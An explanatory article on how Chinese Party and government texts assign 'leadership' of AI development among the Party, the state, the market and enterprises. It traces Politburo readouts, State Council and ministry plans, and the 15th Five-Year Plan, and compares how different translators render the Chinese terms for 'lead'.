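# How China's party-state describes who leads its AI development

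## Who speaks for the party-state on AI, and what do they mean by "lead"?

China's artificial intelligence (AI) sector includes private technology companies, state-owned enterprises, universities and public laboratories. The Chinese Communist Party sets the political direction for all of them and directs the government, which writes the plans. Observers call the party and the government together the party-state. In July 2017 the government issued a national plan for AI, and since then leaders, ministries and official media have regularly stated who should lead its development.

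In English, official statements about who leads China's AI development seem to conflict. The Party, the market and enterprises may all "lead" in a single official text. Much of the conflict disappears once a reader knows what kind of text a statement comes from and which Chinese word "lead" translates.

### The speakers and their texts

The most authoritative statements come from Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the Politburo, the body of about two dozen senior leaders he heads. At ordinary Politburo meetings, as the Center for Strategic Translation explains, members discuss new policy directives. At study sessions, they hear an expert lecture on one subject, and then Xi speaks. AI was the subject in October 2018 and April 2025. The public learns about a session from its readout, a summary published by Xinhua, the official news agency.

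Leaders use a readout to tell officials what matters now, but it sets no deadlines or budgets. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2025 session, the analyst Paul Triolo said such sessions let Xi signal his views to industry and his preferences to the bureaucracy. The signal spreads quickly. For example, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the April readout on its required reading list for May, which it sent to Party committees and branches across the university. Its optional list included an essay by Gao Wen, the scientist who had lectured to the Politburo in 2018, on Xi's statements about AI.

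The State Council, China's cabinet, comes next. Many of its policy papers are titled "opinions" (意见), but they are firmer than the English word suggests. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued opinions on the AI+ initiative, the national policy of spreading AI through the economy, society and government. It addressed them to every provincial government and ministry, told the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning body, to coordinate, and told all regions and departments to carry out the policy in ways that suit local conditions.

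In December, the government of Chongqing, a large municipality in the southwest, issued an action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), citing the State Council's opinions as its basis. The State Council wanted adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027, but Chongqing aims for 70 percent by 2026 and 80 percent by 2027. In its covering notice, the city asks recipients to "carefully implement" the plan, the same phrase the State Council used when it sent *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to the provinces.

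Ministries and commissions turn such instructions into tasks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which leads policy on AI in manufacturing, issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry within months of the 2017 national plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes that the ministry's plan had nearer-term guidance and some concrete metrics. A later ministry-level text, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes the selection of 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) has a narrower reach, overseeing the state-owned enterprises that answer to the central government (central SOEs).

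State media publicise decisions made elsewhere in the party-state. The day after the AI+ opinions became public, China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) presented them as a "guideline" and quoted experts and company executives on the growth they expected. An executive's praise in such an article does not commit the government to anything. A readout also reaches the public through state media, but it has a different standing because it is the official record of what Xi told the Politburo.

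A text's authority depends only partly on the speaker's rank. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang (2025) finds that Party leaders give the greatest policymaking authority to documents they have approved collectively after long internal bargaining. These include Party Congress reports, Central Committee communiqués and five-year plans. By that measure, the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, is a more reliable guide to settled policy than the readout of any one speech.

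Wang also explains that party leaders announce decisions in set phrases, or *tifa* (提法), which officials repeat verbatim to show loyalty. A loose English paraphrase can therefore lose the exact wording that Chinese officials look for.

### How a study session works

According to *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* by the China scholar Yiyi Lu (2007), the Central Committee's Policy Research Office picks the topic of each session and hands it to the relevant ministry. The ministry assembles a research team and proposes lecturers, whom the Party's General Office must approve. The team usually has three months to write the text, which both Party offices check. Officials then attend two or three full rehearsals and comment even on the lecturers' volume and pace. The session should last two hours, with two experts speaking for 40 minutes each, members discussing for 30, and the general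 secretary summing up in ten.

Lu was writing about the years of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, and some details have since changed. For example, the readouts of both AI sessions name only one lecturer. But the broad format has lasted, and the East Asian Institute's *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021) counted 144 sessions by October 2020.

The leaders can summon any expert they like, and Lu argues that informing them is only one purpose of the sessions. The sessions also advertise new policies, help the leadership reach consensus, set an example of study for lower officials and improve the leaders' image. They serve as auditions for lecturers such as Wan Gang, a university president who spoke on science strategy in 2004 and later became science minister. Staff of the General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions did more to get policy carried out than to improve decisions.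 Lu nonetheless judges them to be more about symbolism than policymaking, with effects that are indirect and hard to measure. Outsiders make those effects harder to judge by citing a session as the leadership's endorsement of causes they already favoured.

The public gets a readout of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, but no transcript. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) names the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and reports that Politburo members listened and held a discussion. It leaves out what Zheng told them and what they asked. The rest paraphrases Xi's speech. This may be because, in Wang's account of Party communication, leaders argue in internal channels and use public ones to announce what they have agreed. The readout is therefore unlikely to show whether any Politburo member doubted the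 line on AI.

Official media often give English readers even less detail. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout from the first AI session notes that the English coverage was considerably less detailed than the Chinese. This is probably because the set phrases are meant to instruct Chinese officials, and foreigners don't need to act on them.

Independent translations can also have gaps. CSET's English text of the 2025 readout includes Xi's call for the country to face "disparities" but lacks the sentence that identifies them. That sentence, an admission of weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies, appears in the Chinese original printed beside the translation in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

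### Four Chinese words behind "lead"

Official texts on AI use at least four terms that can end up in English as some form of "lead".

*Lingdao* (领导) means leadership in the sense of a superior's authority over subordinates. The Party has this role. Near the end of the AI+ opinions, the State Council calls for the Party's leadership "throughout the course" of the initiative. The translation matches the Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), in which 党的领导 (the Party's leadership) is to run through the 全过程 (whole process).

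*Yindao* (引导) means guidance, and it usually describes the government's role. The AI+ opinions pair 政府引导, "government guidance", with industry self-discipline. The phrase appears in a paragraph on safety, so its meaning there is narrower than it seems when quoted alone. The Chinese text of the State Council's 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, uses the word more broadly. It lists 规划引导, guidance through planning, among the government's jobs, along with policy support, market regulation and drafting ethical rules.

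*Zhudao* (主导) means playing the leading or dominant part in an activity. The 2017 plan lists "market-led" (市场主导) as one of its four basic principles, and in the April 2025 readout Xi wants an innovation system led by enterprises (企业主导). One heading in the 2017 plan uses *zhudao* alongside *yindao* (引导), "to guide". It says AI funding should be guided by public money and led by the market (财政引导、市场主导). Translating both words as "led" would make the heading meaningless.

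*Zhuti* (主体) is the main body, the actor that carries out most of the work. The 15th Five-Year Plan devotes a chapter to strengthening enterprises' 主体地位, their status as the main body of scientific and technological innovation. Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual version of the draft plan that was made with an AI tool, translates this as "principal position". Other translations use "dominant position" or "mainstay status". "Mainstay" is clumsy but more faithful than "dominant", which suggests that firms command the other participants, a meaning closer to *zhudao*.

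Official usage elsewhere supports the modest reading. The same plan uses 主体 in its ordinary term for business entities (经营主体). *充分发挥新型举国体制优势* (2024), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, applies 创新主体 ("main body of innovation") to government, universities, research institutes and financial institutions as well as enterprises. The plan sets firms apart by promising to strengthen their position in that role.

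Translators disagree even over a single readout. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published its own version of the April 2025 text, which makes three English renderings of the same two phrases:

| Translation | 企业主导 | 新型举国体制 |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua text, translated by CSET | "led by enterprises" | "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" |
| CSIS | "industry-led" | "new national system" |
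| Sinocism | "driven by enterprises" | "new type of nationwide system" |

"Industry-led" is the weakest of the three in the first column, because 企业 means enterprises, or firms, whereas "industry" could include trade associations or a whole sector. 企业 covers both private and state-owned firms, so a call for enterprises to lead is not specifically a call for private companies to lead.

### The new whole-nation system

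The table's other phrase, 新型举国体制 (fairly literally, "new whole-nation system"), is the official name for mobilising national resources behind chosen technologies in a way meant to work with the market. English writers also use "new whole-of-nation system" and "new whole state system", and a reader could easily mistake these translations for different policies.

The older whole-nation system belonged to the planned economy. Li and Yu (2023) give the nuclear weapons and satellite programme as a typical case and describe what such projects had in common: one clear goal, a person or organisation plainly responsible for it, and managers whom cost did not constrain. Competitive sport is another familiar example. Li and Yu trace the "new" version to the fifth plenum, or full meeting, of the 18th Central Committee, which by their account called for using the system's advantages "under conditions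 of a market economy". They follow it through a later plenum to the Party Congress report of 2022. (The economist Ye, in *新型举国体制彰显中国制度和文化优势*, dates the term's first appearance to September 2022, but the earlier plenums rule that out.)

The "new whole-nation system" officially differs from the old one in the role it gives the market. Science and Technology Daily defines it as a combination of the state's ability to concentrate resources on large undertakings, the size of the Chinese market, and the market's "decisive role" in allocating resources, with government, market and society acting together. Zhang and Bai (2025), in *新型举国体制的新特征、运行逻辑与关键落实机制*, quote nearly the same formula from the Party's central reform commission, which wanted government, market and society "organically" combined.

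Outside analysts differ on how much the system relies on the state and how much on the market. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in the DigiChina forum, sees strong government support along with an acceptance that it is the market that can deliver breakthroughs. IGCC (2025), a report from a University of California research institute, treats the system as part of a move towards command and control, and cites the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the leadership created in 2023 under Party oversight. The official definition allows both readings because it lists what the system combines but not in what proportions.

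### Why both can lead at once

The 2017 plan contains all four terms and shows how they fit together. Under the market-led principle, firms are to play the main role (主体作用) in choosing technical routes and setting product standards for their industries. The next sentence calls for a proper division of labour between government and market, and assigns planning guidance and regulation to the government. Much later in the document, under the heading 组织领导 (organisation and leadership), the State Council puts a national leading group in charge of coordination, following the arrangements of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council itself.

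So the Party leads by holding authority over the whole undertaking, and enterprises lead within the part of the work the authorities have assigned them, much as a hospital board and a surgeon can both be "in charge" of an operation. Chinese officials would probably see nothing odd in this pairing. Wang notes that set phrases are often meant to join two aims that seem contradictory, frequently by insisting that the Party must pursue both.

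The four words are used consistently, but the 2017 plan has no rule for cases where a firm's preferred technical route conflicts with a national priority. Only *lingdao* implies the authority to settle such a dispute, and it is reserved for the Party.

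## Whom does Xi Jinping say should lead?

In his main statements on AI, Xi Jinping divides leadership among several actors, and the mix has changed over time. In October 2018 he told the Politburo that China needed stronger leadership and a market-driven path. In April 2025 he called for enterprises to lead innovation and for the country to mobilise its resources behind AI. In July 2026 he told an international audience in Shanghai that China combines an efficient market with a well-functioning government. In the published texts of these statements, he does not name a company or say whether he means private or state-owned ones.

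### The two Politburo sessions

Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) points out that no other science and technology subject had received two sessions. The two readouts cover many of the same topics, so their wording is easy to compare. The quotations below come from DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout and CSET's translation of the 2025 Xinhua text.

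| Passage | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening appeal | Strengthen leadership, plan well, clarify tasks, lay a solid foundation | Use the new whole-nation system, be self-reliant, focus on applications |
| Innovation | A path "guided by demand and driven by the market" | A system "led by enterprises", working with universities, research institutes and users |
| Core technology | Keep it "firmly grasped in our own hands" | Concentrate efforts on high-end chips and basic software |
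| Policy support | More of it, with no list of policies | Intellectual property, tax and spending, procurement, access to facilities, finance |
| Officials | Study the technology, coordinate, work together | No separate instruction |

In 2018, Xi put the appeal to strengthen leadership first and returned to it at the end with orders for "leading cadres at all levels", the officials who run Party and government bodies. They were to study the frontier of science, grasp how AI develops, improve coordination and increase policy support. The 2025 readout has neither the appeal nor the orders, but Xi did credit the Central Committee with having improved the "top-level design" of AI policy. In 2018 the national AI plan was little more than a year old, and officials were still learning what it required of them. By 2025 he could present the Party as having already provided leadership.

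The role of enterprises changed more. In 2018 Xi wanted the country to "foster" AI enterprises and industries that could pull others along. The leader in that readout was AI itself, which Xi compared to the lead goose of a flock. In 2025 he wanted enterprises to lead the innovation system. The party-state's own translation for foreign readers, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "enterprise-led" rather than the weaker "industry-led".

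Meanwhile, the market lost its driving role. In the Chinese text of the 2025 readout, which CSIS prints beside its translation, the word for market (市场) appears only once, when Xi lists China's strengths as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. He is referring to a pool of customers there, and does not give the market a role in choosing between technologies.

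The phrase "new whole-nation system" appears in the opening paragraph of the 2025 readout but not in the 2018 readout, although it was already in Party documents by then. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk interprets the 2025 opening to mean that China will keep up an aggressive industrial policy to bring important supply chains home. Both enterprises and the state therefore have a larger part in the 2025 readout than in the 2018 one.

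The state's role is clearest in the list of policies. Only a government can change tax rules or decide what public bodies buy, so the enterprises that lead would still depend on it for some of their money and customers. The list also includes finance for technology, though this is hard to see in CSET's translation, where Xi asks for well-written "S&T financing documents". The Chinese word 文章, literally an essay, is figurative here. The state's role in computing is less clear, because Xi calls for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure but does not specify who should build or own it, which leaves room for private data centres.

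Neither readout names a company. The absence of DeepSeek from the 2025 readout is striking, because the Chinese start-up had released models that drew worldwide attention only months before. The ChinaTalk contributor thinks DeepSeek was the obvious reason for the session, and notes that a few months of preparation starting in January would have ended in April. Xi also does not distinguish private from state-owned firms, although he had met private entrepreneurs as a group that February. But DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of how Xi regards private companies, because the readout is general throughout and names no state-owned firm or AI product either.

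Companies seem to know that such texts are addressed to them. The day after the 2018 session, Chinese technology firms announced that they would invest more in original research and industrial applications, according to *Tech giants rally to authorities' call* (Ma and Zhou, 2018) in China Daily. Liu Qingfeng, head of the voice recognition company iFlytek, was among those who welcomed the leadership's emphasis on AI. Xi had just called for a market-driven path, and the firms publicly promised this investment at the leadership's request.

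### The visit to Shanghai

On 29 April 2025, four days after the second session, Xi visited the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, an incubator for companies working on large AI models. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) reports that the center has more than 100 enterprises. Xi joined a discussion about self-improving AI agents, tried on smart glasses and asked about the market for the products on display. He called AI "an industry that belongs to young people".

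The visit illustrated the phrase "led by enterprises" with young people in start-ups, but Xi's message to them was close to the readout. He said that China has the data, the industry and the market, and that it needs more policy support and more talent. He also urged Shanghai to take the lead in AI development and governance, which gave a city government a leading role too. Xinhua's article mentions DeepSeek only in a background passage about the region's AI industry and does not attribute the reference to Xi. It does not name the firms in the incubator or say who owns them.

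### Three readings of the 2025 session

Specialists in DigiChina's forum drew different conclusions from the April readout. Kristy Loke thinks it confirms her view of the whole-nation system, in which the state supports breakthroughs in core technology and the market delivers them. She expects the state to play a "pivotal but measured" role. She thinks that DeepSeek's success did not change the strategy, and that Beijing prefers to widen access to computing and data rather than put key resources behind a few chosen champions.

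Parts of the readout fit Loke's description well. Xi wants data to be open and shared, and he singles out no champion. The claim about breakthroughs is harder to find in the text. The phrase "led by enterprises" appears in a paragraph about joining AI research to industry and upgrading traditional sectors. The paragraph before it covers chips and basic software. There Xi uses the language of state mobilisation, saying the country should "concentrate" its efforts (集中力量), and gives enterprises no special role. Loke's description of the whole-nation system draws on wider policy, and the readout alone supports only about half of it.

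Xi came closer to her view nine months later, at a January 2026 Politburo session on future industries, a category of emerging sectors broader than AI. According to the readout in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi said that many such industries arise from breakthroughs that enterprises make step by step. He wanted innovation resources to be concentrated in enterprises, and he wanted the government to provide good services, because these industries take a long time to grow and carry high market risks. But he still invoked the whole-nation system for core technologies. He also told leading officials at all levels to study frontier science, much as he had in 2018.

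Paul Triolo reads the passage on chips and software as a direct response to US policy. He argues that Chinese leaders probably see an existential threat in falling behind in AI while Washington restricts their access to technology, and he sums up the situation as "game on for AI supremacy". The motive is Triolo's inference, since the readout does not mention the United States or export controls. The inference is reasonable, because by April 2025 the United States and its allies had been restricting semiconductor sales to China for more than two years, and the readout lists chips as its first example of a core technology, while the 2018 readout does not mention them.

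However, the theme of self-reliance predates those controls. Xi already wanted core AI technologies in Chinese hands in 2018. "Supremacy" is also stronger than his wording. CSET translates Xi as wanting to "win superiority" in AI, but the Chinese noun is 优势, which CSET translates as "advantages" when Xi praises the whole-nation system. Xinhua's English version is "secure a competitive edge". Triolo's reading is more useful for explaining why the state keeps such a large role in chips than for describing who leads in general.

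Helen Toner, of CSET, was struck by how little had changed. The readout does not mention large language models, reasoning models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not the areas then booming. Toner's observation also broadly holds for the division of labour, though that was not her main point. In both years the Party sets the direction, policy supports the work, and commercial demand or commercial firms drive innovation.

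Her reading fits the details less well. Compared with the 2018 text, the speech gives enterprises the lead, adds the whole-nation system, lists more specific policies and gives the state a larger role as regulator. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI note in the same forum that a full paragraph on safety is unusual in such a high-level text, and that China's leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". They still conclude that the speech amplified existing safety policy rather than redirecting it. The same could be said of what it says about who should lead, except that nobody reading the 2018 text would have concluded that enterprises were in the lead.

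### "An efficient market and a well-functioning government"

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time, and the full text of his speech was made public. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in a later DigiChina forum, notes that he gave his richest earlier speeches on AI to Politburo sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them.

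Xi's (2026) speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, was mostly about international cooperation. In a short passage on China's own record, he credited "interplay between an efficient market and a well-functioning government", along with stronger innovation, the AI+ initiative and a healthy ecosystem in which "all entities" can thrive. He put the core industries of the smart economy at more than 1 trillion yuan.

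The official English translation of the formula is softer than the Chinese. It uses "interplay" where the Chinese verb, 相结合, means "to combine". It also calls the government "well-functioning", which could describe a government that does very little, while 有为 describes one that takes action and gets results.

Xi has used the underlying idea for years. In *The "Invisible Hand" and the "Visible Hand"*, Xi (2014) wanted the market to play the decisive role in allocating resources and the government to perform its own functions better, with each complementing the other. The terms "efficient market" and "有为 government" also have a history in academic economics. Wang Yong and Hua Xiuping (2017), replying to the economist Tian Guoqiang, explain them as part of the "new structural economics" founded by the economist Justin Yifu Lin. They say an efficient market uses price signals to reach an allocation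 in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A 有为 government, which they translate as a "facilitating state", cultivates, supervises, protects and supplements the market, corrects its failures and promotes fairness, in ways that suit each stage of development. They contrast this government with a "limited" one.

In 2020, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a better combination of market and government in economic policy, Zhou and Zhong (2020) reported in China Daily. The experts they consulted said the government should handle what the market cannot, including public services, market supervision and management of the wider economy. A commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) predicts that the market's decisive role will become more prominent during the 15th Five-Year Plan.

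Under this formula, AI firms would compete over products and customers, while the government would support work that they neglect, such as basic research with no early payoff. The formula does not specify who decides that the market has failed, but in practice the government would have to.

The two halves might come into conflict over open-source AI, meaning models that developers release for others to download and adapt. Xi encouraged it in the speech, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China points out in the DigiChina forum that frontier models are expensive to train, and that Chinese firms will be increasingly tempted to keep theirs proprietary to earn revenue. A firm that did so would be following the market but going against what Xi encouraged.

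In the speech, Xi does not mention the Party, the whole-nation system or enterprises as leaders. The full text is available, so these are not gaps in a summary. The most likely explanation is the audience, since he was speaking as head of state to foreign guests and had used all three ideas at home nine days earlier. In an address to Chinese scientists on 8 July, he praised the whole-nation system, called for more organised research and listed AI first among the frontier fields for major national projects. He also wanted to strengthen "the principal position of enterprises in innovation", as translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, and called for stronger leadership by the Party's Central Committee over science and technology.

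Basic research is a partial exception to the enterprises' lead. In remarks that China Daily (2026) reported in May, Xi called for national research institutions and top research universities to play a stronger "leading role", and for enterprises to lead the integration of industry and academia that turns research into products.

Xinhua's official English report of the 8 July speech, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), includes Xi's wish for enterprises to spend more on research but omits both the whole-nation system and the principal position of enterprises.

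## What work do the plans give to government and to firms?

Chinese planning documents turn broad statements about leadership into specific jobs for government and firms. The basic division changed little between 2017 and 2026. The government sets priorities, pays for early research, writes the rules and buys some of the results, while firms develop products and put AI to use. But by 2026 planners were promising firms more say in national research projects and had given the state a larger role in supplying chips, data and computing power.

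### The 2017 plan

Under the market-led principle of the 2017 plan, the State Council left technical routes and product standards to firms. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) also lists many tasks for government, which would run a major national project on AI theory and common technologies, open up public data, write laws and ethical rules, and bring AI into school lessons. Public money would support basic research, shared platforms and demonstrations of new uses. The State Council looked to start-up investors, financial markets and partnerships between government and outside capital for the rest of the funding.

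Firms were to commercialise the technology and could choose the technical route, but the State Council had already set many of the goals. It encouraged research on smart watches, earpieces and glasses, and named unmanned aircraft and speech recognition among the fields in which China should have world-leading companies. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. (Xi's July 2026 figure was for the "smart economy", which may be a wider category.)

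Triolo and Goodrich (2018) write in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion". The State Council also noted in the plan that several leading companies were growing quickly and winning recognition abroad.

This order of events is easy to miss because of how Chinese plans work. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues compare Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. The leadership's view of the period's fundamental tension fills the top glass, and lower-level priorities flow down from it. A plan written this way makes the firms' work appear to follow from the leadership's priorities, even where the firms started first.

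### From slogan to national initiative

The phrase "AI Plus" first appeared in the government's national work report in March 2024. Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024) mentions the initiative in a single clause, in a passage on the digital economy where the government also promises to support platform companies. The whole-nation system and the "principal role of enterprises" appear separately, under science and technology, where the government promises to pool state and non-governmental resources for core technologies and to support enterprises "with distinctive strengths" in leading major research projects.

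Cities and companies had been trying out the "AI+" label for years. The Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces it from a 2016 action plan to a Shanghai pilot zone in 2019 and Beijing's work report in 2020. Security companies used a wave of interest in "AI + security" to offer smart products. On this account, the central government adopted a slogan that others had already tested, and its endorsement led to more plans. The National Energy Administration issued one for the energy sector within ten days of the publication of the August 2025 AI+ opinions.

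### The August 2025 opinions

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. It sets targets of 70 percent adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council does not specify whether these are percentages of people, firms or something else, so it would be hard to show that China had missed the targets.

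In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats the numbers as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts, rather than as real performance targets. Chongqing's higher targets suggest that the signal reached at least one city government, but they are not evidence of adoption there.

Firms would have to do much of the adopting. The State Council encourages them to build AI into their strategy, organisation and business processes, and it hopes for a new group of "AI-native" companies whose operations are built on AI from the start. It also supports using shares and stock options to attract and keep skilled staff. In the English translation of the opinions, the State Council mostly "encourages" and "supports" firms, whereas it instructs the NDRC and the regions with "shall".

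The State Council calls for Party leadership throughout but gives the Party no specific task. The NDRC is responsible for coordination, whereas in 2017 an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology had the equivalent role. Moving this work to an economic planning body makes sense because the policy is more about getting the whole economy to use AI than about inventing it.

The government's main tools are funding and purchasing. The State Council calls for more public finance, fuller use of procurement, and "patient capital", meaning money that can wait years for a return. It also wants better systems for evaluating state-owned capital invested in AI and for managing the risks. These systems could make state investors bolder if they include clearer rules about acceptable losses, because officials who expect blame for every failed investment have good reason to avoid start-ups.

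That sentence on state-owned capital is the only one that mentions ownership. Elsewhere the State Council writes of "enterprises" and never singles out private ones. Private start-ups and central SOEs receive the same encouragement, so the opinions are poor evidence that Beijing has chosen either to lead.

According to a summary by the financial news site cnyes, the NDRC thinks the policy is needed because people disagree about what AI can do, suppliers and users have trouble finding each other, and projects get stuck in the "last mile" before practical use. An agency whose job is coordination would naturally describe the problem this way, though these obstacles are plausible.

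While asking everybody to adopt AI, the NDRC also tried to stop them from all doing it in the same way. Zhu reports in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* that Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, promised at a briefing on 29 August to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and follow-the-crowd behaviour.

### A "market-led" policy for factories

In January 2026, MIIT and seven other bodies, including the NDRC and SASAC, published opinions on AI in manufacturing. They describe their approach as "market-led", in CSET's translation, but set targets for what the market should produce by 2027. They want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models, and they set targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. They also plan to "incubate" two to three globally influential "ecosystem-dominating enterprises", presumably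 companies whose platforms many others would build on.

This last goal fits badly with Kristy Loke's view that Beijing prefers not to put key resources behind a few chosen champions. The ministries do not name the two or three companies, and they also want to help many small, specialised firms, so competition could still decide the winners. But if officials decide in advance roughly how many dominant firms there should be, they are not leaving the market's structure to competition.

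The ministries encourage central state-owned enterprises (SOEs) and other leading firms to pioneer the use of AI, to open their operations to large-scale AI applications and to develop industrial agents. They also want telecommunications operators and the technology subsidiaries of central SOEs to provide AI services to other companies. The SOEs may matter as much for the AI they buy as for the research they do, because a large state-owned manufacturer can give an AI supplier its first big order, whoever owns the supplier.

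Smaller firms would get help with costs, including "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" from local governments. The ministries also want the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund to attract more "social capital". CSET's translator notes that this term covers money from state-owned enterprises and state-run banks as well as from private investors.

An appendix gives very specific instructions for manufacturing, industry by industry. In textiles, for example, the ministries want micron-level monitoring of yarn tension. Companies may find this a useful guide to what officials will support, but it goes far beyond setting a general direction.

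### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 carries more authority than the ministries' opinions. The Party's overall leadership is the first of its six core principles, and the combination of market and government is the fifth. The technology chapters divide the work by type.

Chapter 8 of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* covers core technologies. In the English version from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, planners promise to improve the whole-nation system and use "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other weak areas. Research teams would also compete openly for key projects, and the government would explore prizes and subsidies awarded after results.

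Chapter 9 lists the "national strategic science and technology forces": national laboratories, national research institutions, top research universities and leading technology firms. The laboratories are to lead major national tasks, and the universities are to be the main force in basic research. The firms are to bring together innovation resources and build industrial ecosystems. Being on this list gives a company standing in national policy, but it probably also makes it harder for the company to refuse work the government considers a priority.

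Chapter 10 covers enterprises as the main body of innovation. Planners promise them a larger role in national decisions about science and technology, and more of the resulting research tasks. Firms that lead these tasks would have more freedom to choose technical routes, pick partners and distribute funds. This goes further than the 2017 plan, which treated firms' choice of technical routes as a general principle, because that choice would now apply inside projects that the state commissions and pays for.

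In Chapter 18 of this plan, planners promise to support "capable private enterprises" in leading major national research projects. In a separate section of the chapter, they direct state-owned capital towards public services, strategic emerging industries and industries important to national security.

The AI+ provisions in Chapter 13 keep the six fields of the 2025 opinions but set no adoption percentages. Planners add that government offices should deploy large language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner", which is more cautious than anything they ask of industry. According to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026), that month's government work report encourages large-scale commercial application of AI in key sectors.

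### Does the call for enterprises to lead concede that they don't?

Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, compares the new five-year plan with the previous one in DigiChina's forum on the plan. The previous plan called once for strengthening enterprises as the main body of innovation, and the new plan gives the idea its own chapter, Chapter 10. Murphy reads this as a tacit acknowledgement that enterprises' role in innovation remains an unsolved problem and is getting worse.

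Murphy sees a mismatch between research and application. A much greater share of research breakthroughs happens in state-run universities and institutes in China than in the United States, while companies have the market knowledge and the profit motive. He doubts that the plan is detailed enough to fix this. For instance, planners want to give companies more data from state-funded projects, but they do not specify who would decide which companies get it.

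Part of his argument is convincing. Governments seldom order what is already happening, so an instruction about the future often suggests what officials think is missing now. Similarly, the NDRC's promise to prevent follow-the-crowd behaviour suggests it had seen some or expected to.

However, an instruction is a poor measure of the gap. Officials repeat set phrases anyway, so repetition alone does not prove failure. The leadership may also care more about the subject than it did in 2021, which would explain a longer passage even if things had not got worse. Murphy is also describing Chinese innovation as a whole, and AI looks like a partial exception, because technology companies were investing in it before the state set targets and DeepSeek was a start-up.

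Planners intend to give leading firms greater autonomy in national projects, but the plan isn't evidence that any firm has received it. Finding out would require looking at who proposed the projects, who controlled their budgets and who could change their direction.

### Who plans, pays for, builds and uses computing power?

Training and running AI models takes a lot of computing power, and all of these documents deal with its supply. In 2017 the State Council wanted more supercomputing and cloud computing centres, but it did not specify who should build them. By 2024 the government was aiming for a "nationally unified computing system". The 2025 opinions added the hubs of "East-West Compute Transfer", a scheme to build data centres in western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, to serve the east coast.

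The five-year plan is the most specific of these texts. The table combines its provisions with the vouchers from the manufacturing opinions.

| Job | Government | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets the national layout, develops hub clusters, monitors and schedules capacity | No stated role |
| Funding | Buys computing services, offers local vouchers | Investment implied by "market-oriented" construction |
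| Building and running | Studies whether to build ultra-large clusters | Build and operate on market terms, offer cloud services |
| Using | Buys capacity for its own needs | Use it for their own work, with lower costs for smaller firms |

In the April 2025 readout, Xi did not say who should build or own this infrastructure. Under what the planners call "market-oriented construction and operation", companies can build and run data centres, though the planners do not specify whether the companies should be private or state-owned. The central government intends to coordinate where the capacity goes.

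Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that location matters so much because local governments had raced to build data centres to meet targets, often with little regard for the power grid or demand. State-owned enterprises and government agencies had added to the waste by running their own small installations. Schaefer thinks the five-year plan reasserts central authority over where capacity gets built and is also meant to move organisations onto large cloud platforms such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. One state-backed think tank estimates cloud use at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States.

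If Schaefer is right, central planners are mainly correcting other parts of the state here, and large technology companies stand to gain customers as a result. More planning does not always mean less business for firms.

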